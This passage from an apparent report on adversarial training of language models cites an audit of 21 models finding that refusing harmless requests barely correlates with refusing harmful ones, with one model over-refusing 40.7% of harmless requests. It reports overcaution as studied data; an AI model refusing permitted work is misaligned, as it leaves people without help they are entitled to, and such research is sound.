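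Refusing more does not in itself make a model safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 language models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. One model refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. The audit compares models with different training, so it doesn't rule out a trade-off within a single method, and the MixAT and self-distillation results suggest one exists.

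### Use in released models

All of this work used open models such as Zephyr, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and several groups have published their trained versions. None of the papers reports that an AI company uses embedding perturbations to train a chat model it offers to the public.
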